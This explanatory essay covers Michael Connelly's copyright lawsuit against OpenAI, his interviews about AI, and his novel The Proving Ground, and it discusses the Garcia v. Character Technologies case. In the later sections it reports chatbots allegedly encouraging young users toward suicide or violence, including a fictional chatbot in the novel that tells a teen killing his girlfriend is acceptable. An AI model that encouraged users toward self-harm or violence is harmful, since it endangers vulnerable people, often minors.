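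The logs are more useful than the expert's test for judging lost sales, because nobody would send millions of prompts to avoid buying a book. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports fair use, law professor Sag (2026) argues that courts should judge outputs "under realistic conditions". The expert's test is better evidence that the models have kept some of the authors' wording.

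In a July motion for sanctions, The New York Times (2026) accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and skewing the sample by replacing millions of the conversations the plaintiffs had requested with others. These accusations come from an opposing party and are not court findings.

### The evidence of market harm

The case will probably be decided on the effect on the market, which the authors call the most important factor. Their main theory, "market dilution," is that an AI-written thriller competes with Connelly's books even if it copies nothing from them, and that OpenAI could build the model that wrote it only by copying books like his. OpenAI replies that copyright has never protected authors from competition by new books that don't copy their words.

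OpenAI's economist, Gregory Leonard, found no systematic fall in the sales trends of the plaintiffs' books after OpenAI launched its products, and no significant effect on prices. He then compared more than 100 of the books with a control group that OpenAI had not used for training, and again found no significant difference. Microsoft similarly concludes in its own brief that the plaintiffs predicted the loss of their livelihoods but found no support for this in years of evidence-gathering.

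Leonard's control group is a poor test of dilution. If AI-written books take sales from human authors, they take them from all human authors, whether or not OpenAI trained on their books. Sales in both groups would fall together, and the comparison would show no effect. He also excluded some of the plaintiffs' books from this comparison because they sold too few copies, and those books are probably the most likely to suffer. His study of sales trends over time is more relevant because it doesn't depend on a control group.

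The Authors Guild argues that courts can rely on logical inference. It cites research on the wider market, including one paper that found a "depressive effect" on sales of books by humans, but doesn't offer a rival analysis of the plaintiffs' own sales. In the 2023 complaint, most of the people who had already lost income were copywriters and web writers, not novelists.

Connelly is not a good example of harm from market dilution. His reported worldwide sales have kept rising since ChatGPT appeared, and people buy a Bosch novel because he wrote it. Vince Chhabria, a California judge, made this point about well-known authors in a similar 2025 case, *Kadrey v. Meta*. He ruled for Meta because the authors there had not proved harm, but he thought dilution could defeat fair use in a case with better evidence. A less famous crime writer who depends on readers browsing for something new would make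 a stronger plaintiff.

The authors also claim lost license fees. They count more than 120 public agreements between AI companies and content owners, and estimate that payments for licenses and past use total well over $1 billion. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, supports them on this. OpenAI calls the argument circular because nobody owes a fee if the use is fair, so the lack of a fee isn't evidence that the use was unfair. Both California judges who have considered the question agreed with OpenAI.

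The US government sided with OpenAI in a statement of interest filed on September 1, 2026. It argues that training is fair use and that requiring license fees would leave AI development to the largest technology companies (United States, 2026). A footnote extends this reasoning to book authors. The government says its interest in the case is in keeping America's lead in AI, and its view does not bind Stein. The statement covers only training, so the LibGen downloads remain a separate question.

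### *Bartz v. Anthropic* and the price of a book

The closest comparison is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors against the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In 2025 Judge William Alsup, also in California, held that training on books was "spectacularly" transformative. He rejected the dilution theory, comparing the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. But he treated Anthropic's collection of pirated books as a separate use that was not fair.

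Both sides in Connelly's case therefore quote Alsup. OpenAI relies on what he wrote about training and says that, unlike Anthropic, it never set out to build a general-purpose library. The plaintiffs rely on what he wrote about piracy and argue that OpenAI kept its copies and used them for other purposes. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from LibGen as part of training, so the two California decisions conflict on this point, and Stein doesn't have to follow either.

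Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 500,000 works, according to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI must face copyright infringement* (2025), a blog's copy of a news report. That is $3,000 per work before legal fees. A settlement sets no precedent, and Alsup had already approved the training, so the sum is better read as payment for the pirated copies than as the price of a training license. If OpenAI paid the same rate for all 46 works that the complaint attributes to Connelly, it would pay $138,000, before deducting fees and any share for his publisher.

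## What Connelly says about AI, in interviews and in The Proving Ground

Connelly's suit is about copying, but his opinions on AI go beyond copyright. He gave most of them in interviews between October 2025 and April 2026, after *The Proving Ground* came out. He thinks AI will do a great deal of good, but that companies are developing it with too little foresight and government control. He also expects it to put writers and publishers out of business one day, although he finds the AI fiction he has read "soulless".

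### Benefits and guardrails

"AI is good, and it will change the world for the better," Connelly told The Irish Times in October 2025. That fall he told The Strand Magazine that most of its effects are "fantastic advances", and mentioned medicine and communications. He said much the same to the New Zealand radio station Newstalk ZB (*Michael Connelly 'raises a flag' on AI in newest Mickey Haller novel*, 2025) and to How I Write in early 2026. He doesn't point to a particular advance in any of these interviews, so this is more a general impression than an argument. He raises the best objection himself, telling Newstalk ZB that for every great invention, somebody is looking to turn it against people.

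Connelly complains about the lack of foresight, government control and "common sense". As evidence, he cites a handful of cases in which a chatbot seems to have led a young person toward violence or suicide. He told The Strand that a 14-year-old can fall under the influence of "basically a robot that's been programmed by much older people." He hasn't proposed any particular law. In *Michael Connelly Takes on AI*, an interview with Maguire (2025) for The Sydney Morning Herald, he asks whether there should be more or better guardrails and hopes the copyright suits will lead to some regulation. He also pointed out to her that it is Haller who calls AI the Wild West.

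Connelly was exaggerating when he told The Strand that AI was "pretty much an unregulated world". Ordinary law already applied to chatbots, and a Florida mother was using it to sue a company over her son's death. On October 13, 2025, six days before The Irish Times published its interview, California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and at least every three hours they must remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine. The law doesn't regulate the whole industry, which was Connelly's concern, but it covers Los Angeles, where Haller practices.

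Character.AI, the company in the Florida case, introduced parental controls and later banned users under 18 from open-ended chat, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). It made these changes after several families had sued, so the lawsuits may have achieved some of what Connelly wants from government.

John O. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted by JURIST, makes a serious argument against the kind of lawsuit Connelly writes about. McGinnis opposes strict liability for AI, under which a company pays for harm even if nobody proves it was careless. He argues that a court sees the person a system harmed but not all the people it helped, so it may discourage products that do more good than harm. Connelly can't easily dismiss this, because he also believes that most of AI's effects are good. The argument is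 weaker against an ordinary negligence claim, in which a company that took reasonable care doesn't have to pay.

### "Soulless" fiction and the end of publishing

In an interview that the British magazine Prospect published on April 7, 2026, Connelly was much gloomier about his own trade. The headline has him saying that AI is going to destroy literature, but his quoted remarks don't include those words. He said that if AI can tailor books about characters a reader loves, "there's going to be no publishing industry", and eventually publishers and writers will all disappear.

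Connelly takes ten or eleven months to write a novel, and a reader who wants another Bosch book sooner could ask an AI to write one. Copyright can protect a character as well developed as Bosch, so a company that sold such books openly would probably need Connelly's permission, but it would be harder to stop readers from making them at home.

The prediction also assumes that readers won't care who wrote the book, which is more plausible for an unknown author than for Connelly.

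Some writers reply that AI is a tool that somebody still has to use well. The Canadian novelist Stephen Marche used AI tools to produce 95% of the text of his novella *Death of an Author*. The Creative Penn (2023), a podcast for authors, introduced its interview with him by arguing that human intention and the author's skill direct the AI. His novella shows that a writer could direct the tools available in 2023, but not that later models will need as much direction.

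"I've read some AI-created fiction, and it feels soulless," Connelly told Prospect. He didn't name the fiction or the program. He seems to have meant the quality of the writing, not just the lack of a human author, because he said that it "feels" soulless and went on to say that AI will improve. Readers could test a claim about quality by rating passages without knowing which ones a novelist wrote. Connelly's own reading was not such a test, because he evidently knew that the fiction came from a machine.

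He may also have read poor examples. Jane Friedman's blog, which covers the publishing business, quotes a speaker who argues that ChatGPT is a bad measure of what AI can write because its makers deliberately made it bland. In the Australian literary magazine Kill Your Darlings, a writer who has sworn off AI wishes it were "pure crap" but admits that it is "quite good" and much easier than doing the work oneself, and thinks this makes it dangerous. The writer's point supports Connelly's fears better than his own remark about soullessness does, since bad machine-made novels would be little threat to publishing.

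Connelly told Prospect that he joined the lawsuit for writers without his resources and was not looking for a windfall. He wants AI companies either to stop scraping novels or to negotiate payment. He told Maguire that the training was like piracy and objected that OpenAI had used 41 of his books without telling or asking him. A contributor to Writer's Digest's *Think AI Is Bad for Authors?* takes nearly the opposite view and wants any widely used AI tool "to have read Michael Connelly". He adds that nobody can determine how much one author has influenced what a model writes. If so, a fair payment to Connelly would be hard to calculate, but OpenAI may still have needed his permission.

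When New Statesman's *Michael Connelly Q&A* (2026) asked in January what was bugging him, Connelly answered "Artificial intelligence." Later in the questionnaire he was asked whether we are all doomed and replied, "It appears so", but that question didn't mention AI, so his answer isn't evidence of what he thinks about it. His remarks to Prospect are darker than those of the previous fall, though this may only be because they concern books. In February he was still telling How I Write that AI could change things "brilliantly for the better" as well as bring things down.

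### *The Proving Ground*

Connelly told How I Write that he wanted a story that would "put AI on trial". A courtroom suited him because each side calls witnesses to counter the other's, so he could include every point of view that interested him. He has said repeatedly that the book doesn't tell readers what to think, though he told Maguire, "I do like to plant questions."

By the start of the novel, Connelly's eighth about Haller, the lawyer has switched from criminal defense to public-interest civil suits and replaced his Lincoln with an electric Chevrolet Bolt. Haller had decided to change his life at the end of the previous book. Connelly also had a practical reason for the switch. He told Hicks that after seven books about defending people accused of crimes, the formula "was going to get old for me".

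Haller's client is Brenda Randolph, whose daughter Rebecca was killed by her former boyfriend, 16-year-old Aaron Colton. Aaron had grown close to Clair, a companion chatbot that Tidalwaiv Technologies makes for teenagers. Clair told him it was okay to kill Rebecca for her disloyalty, according to the plot summary in Bookreporter's *Michael Connelly, author of The Proving Ground*. Haller sues Tidalwaiv, and the company's founder, Victor Wendt, wants to settle because a verdict could wreck a merger. Connelly rewrote much of the book to bring in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, which destroyed his own house in Malibu. In the novel, Haller's ex-wife loses her home.

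The reporter Jack McEvoy asks to watch the case so he can write a book about it, and Haller puts him to work on the many documents that Tidalwaiv has had to hand over. Connelly has used McEvoy to look at new technology since *The Poet* (1996), which dealt with the early internet. Later McEvoy novels were about data storage and DNA analysis. "He's my guy to say, 'This is the new world,'" Connelly told The Irish Times.

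McEvoy is also the character most like Connelly, who says this may be why he has written so little about him. With Bosch or Haller, Connelly has to work out what the character would think or do, but with McEvoy he just writes what he would do himself. McEvoy's job in this novel is similar to Connelly's own work on it, because Connelly also began with a long legal document about a chatbot.

In a review two months before the book came out, Publishers Weekly called *The Proving Ground* (2025) "riveting" and praised the way Connelly handles the loneliness of adolescent boys and the dangers of AI without slowing the plot. It also wrote that he "effectively dips his toe into topical waters", which is praise for a thriller but doesn't suggest a deep study of the technology.

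### Haller's negligence claim

In a negligence suit, the plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that this failure caused the harm. Haller's best evidence is for the second point. Tidalwaiv launched Clair without training it for a young and vulnerable audience, and ignored safeguards and the ethical concerns of people inside the company.

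Causation is a harder problem, because Clair didn't kill anyone and a company in Tidalwaiv's position can argue that the boy made his own decision. Haller would have to persuade a jury that Rebecca would probably be alive if the company had been more careful.

A novel is a good way to explain what such a plaintiff must prove and how a company might answer. It can't show how often chatbots lead to violence, or whether a jury would find the link convincing, because Connelly decided what Clair said to Aaron and what McEvoy found in the files.

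Connelly's own suit also centers on training, but he objects to OpenAI training its models on his books, whereas Haller complains that Tidalwaiv trained its model badly. Copyright owners don't have to prove carelessness, so a model could be safe for teenagers and still infringe Connelly's copyright.

### The two real cases

The first case that caught Connelly's attention was in England. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to an offense under the Treason Act, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. Connelly has told several interviewers that a chatbot encouraged Chail. He calls the weapon a crossbow in his Strand interview and "a bow and arrow" in Maguire's, but otherwise tells the same story.

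Connelly based the novel's lawsuit on the second case. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Sewell had spent months talking to chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*, the television series based on novels by Connelly's co-plaintiff George R.R. Martin. Connelly obtained the 150-page filing, which he called "the blueprint" for his novel. He says it included 50 or 60 pages of the boy's conversations, and he saw that some of the unusual legal motions would make good drama.

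Several details of the novel resemble Garcia's allegations, which Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarizes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Garcia alleged that one chatbot asked Sewell to stay faithful to it and ignore other women's romantic interest. In the novel, Clair treats a girl's disloyalty as grounds for killing her. Garcia also alleged that Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, much as people inside Tidalwaiv raise concerns about Clair. Until August 2024, app stores rated Character.AI suitable for children of 12.

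Connelly's retelling is less careful than the court record. He told The Strand that the chatbot encouraged the boy to kill himself "so they could be together in eternity." The messages Conway quotes are more ambiguous. In the last exchange, Sewell promised to come home to the character and asked what would happen if he did so right now. It replied, "please do my sweet king". Earlier, he had told it that he would keep living. Connelly may have had in mind other remarks by chatbots about suicide in Garcia's complaint, which Conway mentions but doesn't quote. But he presents as fact what Garcia was still trying to prove. He also told Maguire that the boy's parents sued, when only his mother did.

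### What the Florida judge decided about speech

The companies asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot produces. They said users have a right to receive speech, which a judgment for Garcia would violate. In May 2025 Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, just as an earlier court had let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that "at this stage".

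Conway reasoned that the companies had compared chatbots to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what made them alike or "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." Speech expresses something, and Conway drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in a 2024 Supreme Court case about whether any human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model.

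Conway left open whether AI chat is speech, so the ruling is narrower than some reports suggested. Courthouse News' headline, *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025), overstates the ruling, as did Garcia's lawyer, who told the outlet that a court had ruled for the first time that AI chat is not speech. The company's spokesperson was more accurate in saying that the judge wasn't ready to rule on all of its arguments.

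In a footnote, Conway added that a chatbot is not a "person" and has no protection under the Bill of Rights. She cited a 1983 decision about a talking cat named Blackie. According to the National Constitution Center, the judges joked that Blackie "can clearly speak for himself". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the footnote gratuitous, since nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot itself.

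The free-speech group FIRE objects that Conway broke with a long tradition of protecting new kinds of expression. AEI, a Washington think tank, cites a "mountain" of precedent for the companies' position. Courts have regularly dismissed suits that blame films, games or songs for a suicide or a killing. These precedents are strong, but people made those works, and the companies hadn't explained why a chatbot's replies should count as anyone's expression.

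Conway's other rulings were more useful to a plaintiff like Brenda Randolph. She held that Character.AI counts as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concern the app's design, such as its failure to check ages, and not the ideas in the conversations. She also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the companies had released something that created a foreseeable risk they could control. Under the same reasoning, Haller would do better to attack the way Tidalwaiv built Clair than to rely only on what Clair said. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue. Like Stein in the authors' case, she took the allegations as true, and she did not decide whether the companies had been negligent or whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

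No jury decided those questions either. On January 7, 2026, three months after the novel came out, a court filing showed that Garcia had reached a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants had also settled four other cases, Clare Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The agreement was only "in principle", according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2026) reports that in February an Orlando law firm asked for a share of the money, complaining that nobody had told it about the deal, and that the judge ordered the firm to produce documents to support its claim.
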